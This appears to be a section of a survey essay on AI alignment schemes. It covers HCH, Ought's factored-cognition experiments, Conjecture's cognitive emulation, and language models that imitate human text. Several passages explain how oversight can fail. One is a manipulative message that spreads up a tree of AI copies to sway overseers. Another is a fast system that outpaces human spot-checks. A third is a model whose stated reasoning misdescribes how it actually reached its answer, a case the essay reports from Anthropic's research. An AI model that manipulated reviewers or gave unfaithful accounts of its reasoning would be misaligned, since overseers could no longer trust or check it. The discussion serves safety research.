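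The person specified also changes as the schemes become more practical. Considered judgment and HCH use copies of a single person, so the answer is that person's own. Ought needs many workers with different knowledge and motives, and anyone who used iterated amplification on a serious problem would probably collect the training data from a team with shared software and outside advisers, so the system would learn from a group. If half the team thought cheap fares mattered most and the other half cared more about short waits, the weighting the system learned could depend on who was working when the question about fares came up.

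## Whether many short consultations can replace one long deliberation

HCH and iterated amplification give each person only a short session with a question. Their answers are supposed to be good because many short sessions together can accomplish as much as a long one. In the comments under Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which proposes practicing safety methods on existing AI models, several researchers discussed where this idea came from and turned out to have different versions of it in mind.

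### Two versions of the claim

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, started the exchange by asking why anyone expected HCH to give the benefits of a human thinking for a long time. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Such a bureaucracy may spend a very long time on a question in total, even though no single person in it does.

Cotra replied with the example of choosing where to buy a house. A person might be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighborhoods, and care about dozens of features, such as safety and price. With enough time, they could visit every neighborhood and pick the best. If they had many clones instead, they could send one to check each feature of each neighborhood. Other clones would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighborhood, then compare the neighborhoods in pairs, eliminating one each time, and report the winner to the person.

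Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighborhoods each, and 30 features to check in each neighborhood. That makes 180,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take one person 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work, but the clones could do them simultaneously. The tournament among the 6,000 neighborhoods would then take 13 rounds.

Wentworth answered that this assumes problems can be divided. Cotra agreed, and added that within a larger safety plan, the question that most needs to be divisible is how good an AI system's proposed action is. Christiano confirmed that he hoped HCH would resemble one human thinking for a long time, though nobody knew whether it would, and admitted that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the safety argument needed only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a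 non-expert could be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found this more sensible because it doesn't suggest that a tree of short sessions has the same structure as one long train of thought.

Let HCH(q; p, t) be the tree's answer to question q when every copy is person p with time t. The strong claim is

HCH(q; p, t) ≈ h(q; p, T), where T is much longer than t

and the weak claim is

quality of HCH(q; p, t) ≥ quality of h(q; e, Tₑ), where e is an expert with a normal amount of time Tₑ.

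The strong claim is that many short consultations give the same answer as one long deliberation, and the weak claim is that they give one at least as good. A tree of short consultations could therefore beat an expert at physics and still disagree with what the person consulted in it would conclude about a moral question after ten years. The weak claim also requires a way to score answers, so it is hard to apply to questions without an answer key, which are the ones where a designer would most like to know what a person would think after long reflection.

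Christiano suggested HCH as a way to make "a human thinking 10,000 years" precise. But if HCH defines long deliberation, the strong claim is true by definition and no experiment could test it. To make it testable, someone has to specify the long deliberation separately, including whether the person sleeps, reads and talks to others over the years.

House-hunting shows how the two sides of the strong claim could produce different results. Someone who visits neighborhoods for years will probably discover that they care about something they hadn't listed, such as quiet mornings. A clone who spends 15 minutes on the price per square foot in one neighborhood won't, and the clones who compare neighborhoods work from reports on the original list. The tree could find the best house by the person's original standards, but the long search also changes those standards. Some designers would see this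 as an advantage of the tree, since short sessions leave people less time to drift.

### What the claim assumes

Either version needs four premises.

1. Hard questions divide into parts that fit into one short consultation, and people can find the divisions.
2. People can state each part without losing context that affects the answer.
3. Insight doesn't depend on one mind holding the whole problem.
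4. Checking corrects errors faster than the consultations produce them.

All four depend on how long a consultation lasts and who does the work, so evidence against them from 90-second consultations may not count against them when consultations last three days.

### Finding the divisions

People divide tasks all the time, and they seem to do it sensibly. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. For example, someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might first head for a café they visit every morning, because they can easily plan the rest of the route from there. In the model, a route through a subgoal has the value

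−(number of steps in the route) − (time spent planning it)

and a good set of subgoals maximizes this value on average over the trips a person might have to make.

To test the model, Correa and colleagues had 806 people find their way around small networks of eight locations. The study used 30 such networks. People saw only the links from their current location, apart from an occasional look at the full map. After at least 30 trips, they said which location they would use as a subgoal on various journeys. Their choices fitted the planning-cost model better than rival theories in which people look for clusters in the network or for compact descriptions of good routes. The simple rule of choosing a location that lies on many of the shortest routes fitted best. People who more often declined to set a subgoal tended to take longer routes.

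In the same model, dividing a task can make it harder. In a simple grid, a halfway subgoal reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, because a random walker can easily reach the goal without passing through the halfway point. Whether dividing a task helps therefore depends on how the person or machine will work on the parts.

This is good evidence that people can find useful divisions in a place they have learned, when they will carry out the parts themselves. Someone in HCH has a harder job, because they must divide a question they may never have met and hand the parts to copies who haven't seen the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the example of a person with no background in the relevant physics who must describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. They could ask a helper what supersymmetry is, but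 they would have to understand the reply to choose a useful next question.

### The universality threshold

Christiano is optimistic about such cases because of what he calls universality. A person who doesn't know how to divide a question can ask their helpers how to approach it, which methods suit it and what might be wrong with each method. If the person can understand and use the replies, the helpers can make up for nearly everything else the person lacks. Christiano thinks there may be a threshold of ability and time above which this works.

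Below the threshold, the same help barely makes a difference, as with the four-year-old with an oracle and the adult with only a few seconds. Christiano expects the child to play terrible chess even with the oracle, whereas an adult with a few days would probably play perfectly.

He acknowledges that if there is no threshold, the child's failure is a strong sign that adults would also fail on questions further beyond them. A wiser being might view an adult's tree of consultations the way an adult views the child's. People also can't easily tell which side of the threshold they are on, since a four-year-old wouldn't notice that no one had asked the important question.

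Chess is also an easy case because its rules show how to divide the problem. Political economy has no list of legal moves, so the person has to work out the division as well as carry it out. An adult may well be above the threshold for chess but below it for political economy, and the time needed probably also varies by subject.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Researchers can test the time half of the threshold. In late 2018, Ought had volunteers work in relay on programming puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both an insight and working code. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left, and a new player took over the notes and code. Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, of which they solved four.

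This is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because the attempts were spread thinly. The players spent about 47 hours on 40 puzzles, or roughly 70 minutes per puzzle, and one of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. As the organizers concluded, the relay was therefore probably less efficient than working alone, but most puzzles got too little time to show whether a longer chain would have succeeded. The players also differed greatly in skill, and Ought noted that some could not have solved the puzzles under any arrangement.

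The sessions themselves are more informative than the score. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. This is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's threshold, because help that takes too long to absorb before the session ends is useless until someone cuts it down.

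Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. He expected one of the harder puzzles to take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or about 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, because one person could explain a solution to the next within ten minutes. He later said he would have been considerably more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes. If he is right, tripling each player's time could decide whether a relay succeeds.

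### Keeping the context

In a second set of experiments, Ought arranged the work as a tree and showed each person only one piece, whereas relay players could see the whole problem. Groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In most of the seven one-hour sessions, each person had 90 seconds per piece.

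Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought's staff believed that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. They also decided that 90 seconds made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This replaces a time limit with a limit on information. Both limits keep each consultation small, but under the character limit a person could spend an afternoon thinking hard about a sentence instead of skimming a whole passage in 90 seconds.

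By 2019, Ought had switched from having people divide the work of producing an answer to having them divide the work of judging one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing answers to interesting questions took extremely large trees, and that checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. In the new design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could falsify a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who chose between them in the same way.

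These trees also grew. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but even its own staff found them hard to find.

The most carefully measured experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert. Ought (2020) had an expert read a review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim, either with short quotations or with subclaims, each backed by its own quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

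| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Accuracy rises down the table, as factored cognition would predict, but the evidence is weak. A rule that rejected every claim would have scored 51%. After seeing the data, Ought chose the pass mark and the method of combining several judges' estimates. Other reasonable choices lowered the accuracy of the deepest arguments to 59% or 55%. The gap between the last two rows is one or two claims, and Ought says the results don't show whether those rows really differ.

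The mistakes show how short quotations can lose context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and the full review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered across a text of up to 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs conveying that a film is avant-garde without ever saying so, and short quotations from those paragraphs lose that effect.

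Ought expected deeper trees to help, since more steps leave room to discuss such nuances. That seems plausible for the high-school case, where a helper could ask how old each character is. It is less clear for irony or tone, because someone first has to suspect that the tone matters, and people who see only a quotation have little reason to.

### Insight and the single mind

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) says that imitative amplification, a form of iterated amplification, could produce systems that aren't capable enough if hard problems require flashes of insight that trees of humans can't reproduce. But if a person can always break a task they can't do into easier ones, the method should be able to compete. Hubinger adds that this has to be true only of the trained people who would supply the data.

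Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher with a background in physics, has given a reason to doubt that many short consultations can replace one long deliberation. In his view, a brain contains a huge number of small processes, and a relevant cue may trigger any of them. A person who has lived with a problem for months may suddenly connect it to a remark in an old paper. In a tree, the copy who reads the paper isn't the one who knows about the problem, so someone would have to ask for the connection, which is difficult before anyone has noticed it.

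Defenders reply that ordinary thought already works by producing subproblems, even when it doesn't feel that way. A person wondering how to please a friend may think of fixing something the friend has put up with, and then ask what the friend has complained about. This example shows that an insight can be written down afterwards as a chain of questions, but it doesn't establish whether people could have written the questions in advance, for copies who don't share the thinker's half-formed hunches.

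A tree could also replace insight with exhaustive search. If a million copies each compare the problem with a different old paper, one of them will compare it with the right one. The house-hunting clones succeed this way. The method is wasteful, but it works when someone can list the candidates and recognize a match from a short description. It fails when the useful connection involves three papers at once, or when recognizing it takes weeks of familiarity with the problem.

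Byrnes draws a similar conclusion from his experience of engineering teams. He agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but in his experience they do it by constantly explaining things to one another until they share much of the same understanding. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a change to an algorithm, and somebody has to know about both to see this. He expects that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

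### Errors that spread and errors that cancel

Dividing a question well is of little use if mistakes accumulate across the steps. Suppose a true claim rests on four steps and a judge assesses each step correctly 90% of the time. The judge gets all four right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If five judges vote on each step and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time, and the probability of getting all four steps right rises to 97%. HCH can easily repeat a consultation, so voting seems like a simple way to reduce errors.

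The main weakness of relying on many short consultations is that the judges' errors may not be independent. On the film reviews, Ought examined nine false claims that got through under one choice of settings. In eight, the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one argument established that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading and that the film was political. The judges accepted this as proof that the reviewer was glad the film's political message was spreading. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Adding more judges with the same bias doesn't cancel it, and copies of one person would share more biases than Ought's volunteers did.

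Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts. The critical question is whether the step that corrects errors introduces more of them than it removes. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, and a round of checking corrects a fraction c of those and spoils a further share b of all answers, the new error rate is roughly

e′ = (1 − c)e + b

and repeated checking drives it towards b/c. With checks that catch half of all errors and add errors to 5% of answers, an error rate of 20% falls towards 10%. With checks that catch only a tenth, it climbs towards 50%. Christiano's intuition is that careful people can stay on the good side of this line, because a tree can afford to scrutinize reasoning in far more detail than anyone does now. The relay offers a small warning. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code persisted to the end of a chain of 41 players, none of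 whom could find it in ten minutes.

Some errors are worse than random ones because they spread. Christiano imagines an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to reply with V, whatever the question. If every copy returned V, their answers would be consistent with one another, but HCH would have reached the worst kind of solution. He thinks anything so extreme is unlikely, since people would still answer easy questions directly. Wentworth describes a milder version, in which a copy far down the tree ignores its question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is gripping, each copy above may pass it on, whether or not it is correct. A big enough tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those most persuasive to people with 15 minutes to think.

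### The evidence from organizations

Wentworth made his fullest case in a 2022 post that he introduced as a deliberately one-sided rant. He argued that nobody needs new experiments to find out whether people can divide intellectual work well, because companies try to do it every day with a lot of money at stake. The usual defense of HCH is that its members, unlike bureaucrats, all want to help. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats want to help too, and that their organizations fail because coordination is hard.

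One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but knows little law, and works with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contract law would. He used the example to argue against a kind of experiment Cotra had proposed, in which people without expertise try to get expert-quality work out of an AI model that has the expertise. Cotra considered the outcome uncertain, but Wentworth thought it was already known from centuries of contracts.

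The example fits Cotra's experiment better than it fits HCH. In HCH, every copy knows what the owner wants but none knows any law, so the difficulty is learning the law in short sessions. We learn little about that from an owner and a lawyer who misunderstand each other. Wentworth also bases the comparison on what he has seen at work, without measurements.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, objected that economists usually explain the failings of organizations by the conflicting interests of their members. Copies of one person have no such conflicts, and a tree has unlimited free labor for coordination, which no company has. Wentworth replied that startups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though people there mostly wanted the same thing. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic, where the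 housemates trusted one another completely but still spent hours each week negotiating who could do what. Once they agreed to pay each other for the infection risk they imposed, most of the negotiation stopped. The payments helped because no one could easily tell what an activity was worth to someone else. Dai accepted that such difficulties exist but still asked why unlimited free labor wouldn't overcome them.

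Shah replied by pointing to other differences. If one AI model plays every role, its designers can work out an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. The tree of consultations can also grow so large that, after 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each, it approximates an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human institution could. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said people should be testing it if so much depended on it. The point about size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

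Towards the end of the exchange, Wentworth agreed that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone. But he pictured them in a room together, talking at length and running experiments, and thought they would refuse to work as a tree. He was pessimistic about delegating work in short sessions. Much of the evidence that teams outperform individuals comes from teams like the one he imagined, so it supports HCH less than it may appear to.

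### Language models that divide tasks

AI researchers have built systems in which a language model divides a task among copies of itself. These systems test models rather than people, but they keep the parts of a task more strictly self-contained than most human experiments do. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B either solve a problem directly or split it into parts. The model then solved or split each part in the same way and merged the results. When splitting a part, it saw only that part, not the larger problem it came from.

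One task was to pick out a particular letter from each word in a list and join the letters together. When the examples to learn from came from this same task, splitting did not help on lists of fewer than 20 words, but on lists of 50 it beat the other methods, which used a similar amount of computation. When the examples came from other kinds of task, splitting began to beat the other methods somewhere between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, replacing each word with its length and reversing the order, this happened between five and seven words.

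Splitting a list and merging the results can each introduce errors. On a short list, the model is already nearly always right without these steps, so they mostly do harm. On a long list, direct answers are so unreliable that splitting is worth the risk. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that a mistake in a part often carried over into the final answer, even though they had told the model that it could fix errors while merging. Newer models can handle much longer lists unaided, which has probably changed the lengths at which splitting starts to help. Both tasks are also much easier to divide than a film review.

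People may have a crossover point as well, and if so, the tasks in Ought's experiments were probably too small to reach it. One person could finish any of the tasks with a known solo time in five to 90 minutes, so dividing them added overhead with little benefit. The factored claim concerns questions too big for one person, which are very expensive to test. In the SAT sessions, dividing the work multiplied the time by about twelve. If the same ratio held for a question that takes one person a month, a single trial would need a year of paid work, split into tens of thousands of 90-second pieces.

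## Cognitive emulation and models trained on human text

Ought ran sessions with real people, so it had to fix the deliberation conditions, including how many seconds or characters each person got. Designers who appeal to human reasoning without running sessions can leave these conditions unstated. Conjecture, an AI company in London, left most of them unspecified in its plan for safe AI, and anyone who trains a language model on human text does the same by default.

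### Humanlike steps in a human range

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building AI systems, called CoEms, that reason as people do and stay within a roughly human range of ability. A CoEm that played chess would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Conjecture wanted systems whose abilities a developer could predict and bound in advance, which it considered a much easier problem than building a system that people could trust to pursue their interests unsupervised.

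Conjecture planned to emulate thought processes rather than neurons. Its systems could use neural networks or ordinary code, as long as the results were what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers use the keyword "unsafe" to mark code that lacks the usual guarantees about memory. It wanted developers to similarly track all the parts of a system that nobody understood, which it called "Magic", and to use as few of them as possible.

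Conjecture acknowledged that much of human intuition is also Magic by this definition. A chess player who commented on the proposal described choosing moves through a shallow search and an opaque sense of which moves look good, built up through puzzles and games. The player thought DeepMind's program AlphaZero worked in much the same way. If so, a system that was good at chess for human reasons would consist largely of pattern recognition that nobody could explain. A designer may therefore have to choose between a system that plays well for human reasons and one whose reasons people can understand.

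Conjecture based its safety argument on people's long experience of the conditions under which human thinking works tolerably well. Laws and institutions rely on those limits. Conjecture didn't assume that people are inherently safe, and it expected human thinking to hold up no better than other kinds under extreme conditions, such as 100,000 years of repeated self-improvement. Its test of a real CoEm was whether it could replace the people in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

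Another part of the proposal makes this test harder to pass. Conjecture expected that developers could mostly separate emotions, values and desires from humanlike thinking, leaving a system they could direct at many tasks. Yet it also listed emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits among the human limits that laws take for granted. Shame or fear of prison may stop an accountant from hiding a loss. A system that felt neither would need another reason not to hide it, even if it did the accounts exactly as the accountant would.

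### From human reasoning to reliable software

Conjecture described how to engineer cognitive emulation in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Developers would build a system from components, use language models sparingly and train each model for a specific, predictable task. Over time they would collect a library of "macros", or reusable routines for human-level work. Users could read and edit the steps, and a person would stay involved throughout.

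In *2 Years*, Conjecture's chief executive, Leahy (2024), also promised reliability. Hybrids of language models and ordinary software would perform simple steps with perfect accuracy, and developers would combine these steps into harder tasks. Such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

This changed the human standard. In the original proposal, a CoEm was meant to fail in humanlike ways when in doubt. A person who gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time completes all ten correctly only about 90% of the time. A system that never slips is closer to the limits-removed reading of the standard than to the observed one. Customers would surely prefer such a system, but experience of how people fail would be less useful for predicting its failures. For example, a tired clerk might misread one invoice in a hundred, while a system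 that perfectly follows a mistaken instruction would get every invoice wrong.

By the end of 2024, Conjecture was presenting its work as a new kind of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour (2024) say in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* that people want AI to carry out the kind of instructions they could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. One inspiration was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. Because people can read these programs, Voyager could gain abilities without its underlying model becoming a bigger black box.

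Voyager also shows that a system can be confusing even when its parts are readable. Its library included sensible programs such as "craftChest", but also "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which Leahy and Alfour considered badly designed. They wanted people to review such programs before they run, pause them while they run and examine a record afterwards.

Cognitive emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases. One milestone would be to turn mathematicians' proof techniques, which spread mostly by word of mouth, into reusable software. But Leahy and Alfour postponed their account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it. Without that account, developers have no general way to tell which steps count as humanlike.

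### Which conditions Conjecture fixed

| Condition | What Conjecture specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone of roughly human-level ability; later, an intern | The intern's training and experience |
| Time budget | Nothing | How long the person has, and how fast the system runs |
| Aids | Ordinary software, databases and records of each run | Whether the person in the comparison has them too |
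| Company | A human user or developer who can step in | How often they step in, and how much they contribute |
| Delegation | Components that each handle a specific task | How many components or copies may work at once |
| Instructions | Explicit steps that people can read and edit | What to do when a step is ambiguous |
| Setting | A careful user | The stakes, and how long the system may run |

The intern is the most specific of these entries, but it still leaves a lot undecided. If the sheet of paper says "Read this contract and flag anything odd", an intern who studies law and has a day will flag different clauses from one who studies chemistry and has ten minutes.

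The missing aids also make the "human range" uncertain. Another commenter on the proposal pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. A developer who promises to keep a system within the human range therefore has to say which tools the human has.

### The same steps, a thousand times faster

Suppose a CoEm takes exactly the steps an intern would take, but a thousand times as fast, without getting tired and with a perfect record of everything it has done. In one day it does 24,000 hours of work, which would take a person about 12 years at 2,000 hours a year. An inspector could look at any single step and find it human. But the answer at the end of the day corresponds to what an intern would say after 12 years of tireless work with perfect notes, which nobody has ever observed.

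Speed makes no difference to the result of some tasks. An intern who adds up expenses correctly gets the same total at any speed. But speed matters for open-ended tasks, such as planning a lawsuit or looking for security flaws in a bank's software, where 12 years of ordinary steps could turn up options that no intern would find in a day.

Speed can also defeat controls designed for human work. If an intern handles 40 invoices in an eight-hour day and a manager checks one in ten, the manager checks four. A system that treats each invoice just as the intern would, but works a thousand times as fast, handles 40,000 in the same time, and the manager would have to check 4,000. Perfect notes don't solve this, because someone has to read them. If reading about a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, the record of one 24-hour run would take a person more than a year of full-time work to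 read.

So the fast system meets a standard for each step but fails one for its overall range of ability. Conjecture's safety argument requires the second standard, because the argument relies on conditions that people know from experience. At this speed, a system does a century of humanlike thinking in about five weeks.

A designer could fix the problem by limiting the system's speed, the length of its runs and the number of copies. Critics of the proposal pointed out that these limits would make the system less useful. One argued that a single CoEm at human speed offers little that an employer can't get by hiring someone, while a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed would be a completely different AI system. This argument probably understates how useful a system between those two extremes could be. A system at human speed could still be useful if it cost a tenth of a salary.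 Developers could also restore it to an earlier state and run it through thousands of test cases, which nobody can do with an employee.

Leahy acknowledged in a 2023 interview that he expected developers could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing some variables, and said that it would then no longer be safe. The bound would therefore depend on the people in charge leaving those variables alone.

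### Other objections, and the end of the program

Some readers doubted that society is good at keeping human-level agents safe. One pointed to the companies racing to build powerful AI, which are made up of people and subject to ordinary laws. A defender replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. The reply is fair, but those improvements came from decades of mistakes and corrections, and the corrections worked because producers didn't change much faster than regulators could respond.

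Others thought Conjecture couldn't build a useful CoEm in time. Researchers had spent decades trying to build intelligence from understandable parts before deep learning overtook them. One sympathetic commenter expected the project to take 10 to 15 years and other AI systems to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. Supporters answered that an unusual plan with a small chance of great success was worth trying when nobody had a good alternative.

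The proposal was also hard to judge because Conjecture withheld most technical details, fearing that they would help competitors racing to build more powerful systems. Critics who reviewed the company's work in 2023 complained that it hadn't answered requests for a concrete research path. The 2024 roadmap partly addressed this complaint with a programming language and a platform that people could try, though it described the language as an early proof of concept.

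The program is now over. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online digest of his interviews and writing, links the company's change of direction to a move into products in 2025, under pressure from limited funding and commercial competition. Neither the original proposal nor the later documents report a trial in which a CoEm took a person's place, so the company's closure doesn't show whether the idea could have worked.

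### What a model of human text imitates

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it written by people. These people worked under many different deliberation conditions, although the resulting model is often described as an imitation of a human. The collection may include a forum reply that someone typed in a minute, an encyclopedia article that hundreds of people revised over ten years, and a physics paper that depended on a supercomputer. The text seldom records how long the work took, what the author looked up or who helped. HCH also leaves the person and the time budget unspecified, but a designer can choose them, whereas nobody can recover them for most existing text.

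If x is the text so far, y a possible continuation and C a complete setting of the seven conditions, a perfect predictor would give y the probability

P(y | x) = Σ P(C | x) · h(y | x; C)

where the sum runs over all settings C. The model's output is thus a mixture of what people write under different conditions, weighted by how likely each setting is, given the text so far.

In the lecture example, the model that minimized its squared error predicted a rating nobody had given. A language model that has learned the same mix of ratings writes "8" nine times in ten and "3", the source-checked rating, the rest of the time. People gave both ratings, but a user who sees only one can't tell whether it came from 30 seconds of thought or six hours.

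The earlier text changes the weights. Suppose 60% of source-checked reviews mention an archive in their first line and only 2% of quick reviews do. After a first line of this kind, the probability that the review is source-checked rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 77%

and the model will probably go on to write "3". This is why it can help to ask a model for a careful expert's answer. But the request only changes whose writing the model imitates. If the lecture is new, nobody has checked its sources, and the model may produce a convincing imitation of a source-checked review with no checking behind it. A model that can search the web might do the checking itself, in which case its answer depends on its own research as well as on how people write.

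Text also leaves out most of the work that produced it. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and an essayist may rewrite the first paragraph after finishing the last. A model that imitates the finished essay has to produce that first paragraph before it has written the rest. Training on drafts and rough notes would help, but people rarely publish them.

Imitating human text doesn't keep a system within the human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Somewhere online there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer an instant. But the product comes first in the text, so a model can predict the primes only by factoring it, which no person could do for large enough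 numbers.

Today's chatbots are trained only partly to imitate human text. After that stage, developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers and on problems where a computer can check the result. Ratings again raise the question of how long each rater had and what they could look up. Automatic checks remove the human standard, because a correct program earns the same reward whether or not any person would have written it that way.

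### Centaur and the conditions of psychology experiments

One way to avoid unrecorded conditions is to train on experiments, where researchers have written the conditions down. Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), using 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices on tasks such as gambling, memory and category learning. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur.

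During training, only the choices counted. For a session with choices c₁ to cₙ, Centaur minimized

−Σ log P(cᵢ | the session up to choice i)

so it always had the person's real earlier choices when predicting the next one. On people it hadn't seen in training, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama in nearly every experiment, and nearly always better than psychologists' specialized models. It still did well when Binz and colleagues gave a familiar task a new cover story, such as one about magic carpets instead of spaceships, or added a third option to a gambling task that had two.

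Centaur's human standard is much better defined than that of a model trained on web text, because the people were mostly volunteers who worked alone on short tasks with fixed instructions and a few permitted responses. But the same narrowness limits its uses. The data don't show how those people would have chosen after a week of thought or a conversation with a colleague. A designer who wants slow, researched judgments on public policy would learn little about them from millions of quick choices between two slot machines.

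Critics have questioned whether Centaur captures human thinking even within this range. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. It would also give a reaction time of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. These results matter for a human standard because the seven-digit limit is the kind of condition Centaur was supposed to have learned from people's behavior.

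In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding replaced the original task instructions with an order to always give one particular response. Anyone who understood this order would follow it. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It predicted those choices better when given the original instructions, so the instructions had some effect. Still, a model that responds too little to instructions can't be relied on to predict how people would answer if the instructions changed.

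Part of Centaur's success may come from having access to people's real earlier choices. If a person has picked the left machine nine times in a row, predicting "left" again is likely to be right and requires no understanding of the game. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play whole sessions by itself, with only its own earlier choices to build on. Its behavior then differed systematically from people's. This test is harder and more relevant, because a system meant to answer in a person's place won't have that person's earlier answers.

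Binz and colleagues also use Centaur to find better theories. In one case, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple written-down strategy did not, and used those choices to improve the strategy. The criticisms matter less for this use, since psychologists can test the improved strategy on people.

### Reasoning length and human thinking time

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the length of this text is a natural comparison for human thinking time. De Varda and colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and models seven kinds of problems, timed the people, and counted the tokens (short pieces of text) in the models' reasoning. Within each kind, problems that took people longer tended to need more tokens. The kinds that took people longest,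 such as puzzles about patterns in colored grids, also needed the most tokens, while arithmetic needed few.

The developers hadn't trained the models to match human times. The result suggests that much of what makes these problems hard for people also makes them hard for models. But it doesn't show that people and models solve them in the same way, because different methods can require the same amount of work.

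Suppose two people look for a name in an unsorted list of n names. One reads from the top and the other from the bottom. If the name is in position k, the first person reads k names and the second reads n − k + 1. Over all positions, each reads an average of (n + 1)/2 names. Their average times would therefore match for lists of any length, even though they search in opposite directions. The difference appears only when their times are compared across positions in a list of fixed length, because the first person finds a name near the top sooner than the second does.

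De Varda and colleagues' comparisons within each kind of problem are a step towards such a test and rule out some methods. But many methods of arithmetic take longer with bigger numbers. To tell these methods apart, researchers would need to compare mistakes as well as times on problems that are easy by one method and hard by another.

Reasoning that reads like a person's may not describe how a model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People had written that explanation many times in its training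 text. An inspector who read only the explanation would have approved every step, even though the model hadn't found the answer that way.

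## Unlimited and idealized deliberation as the standard

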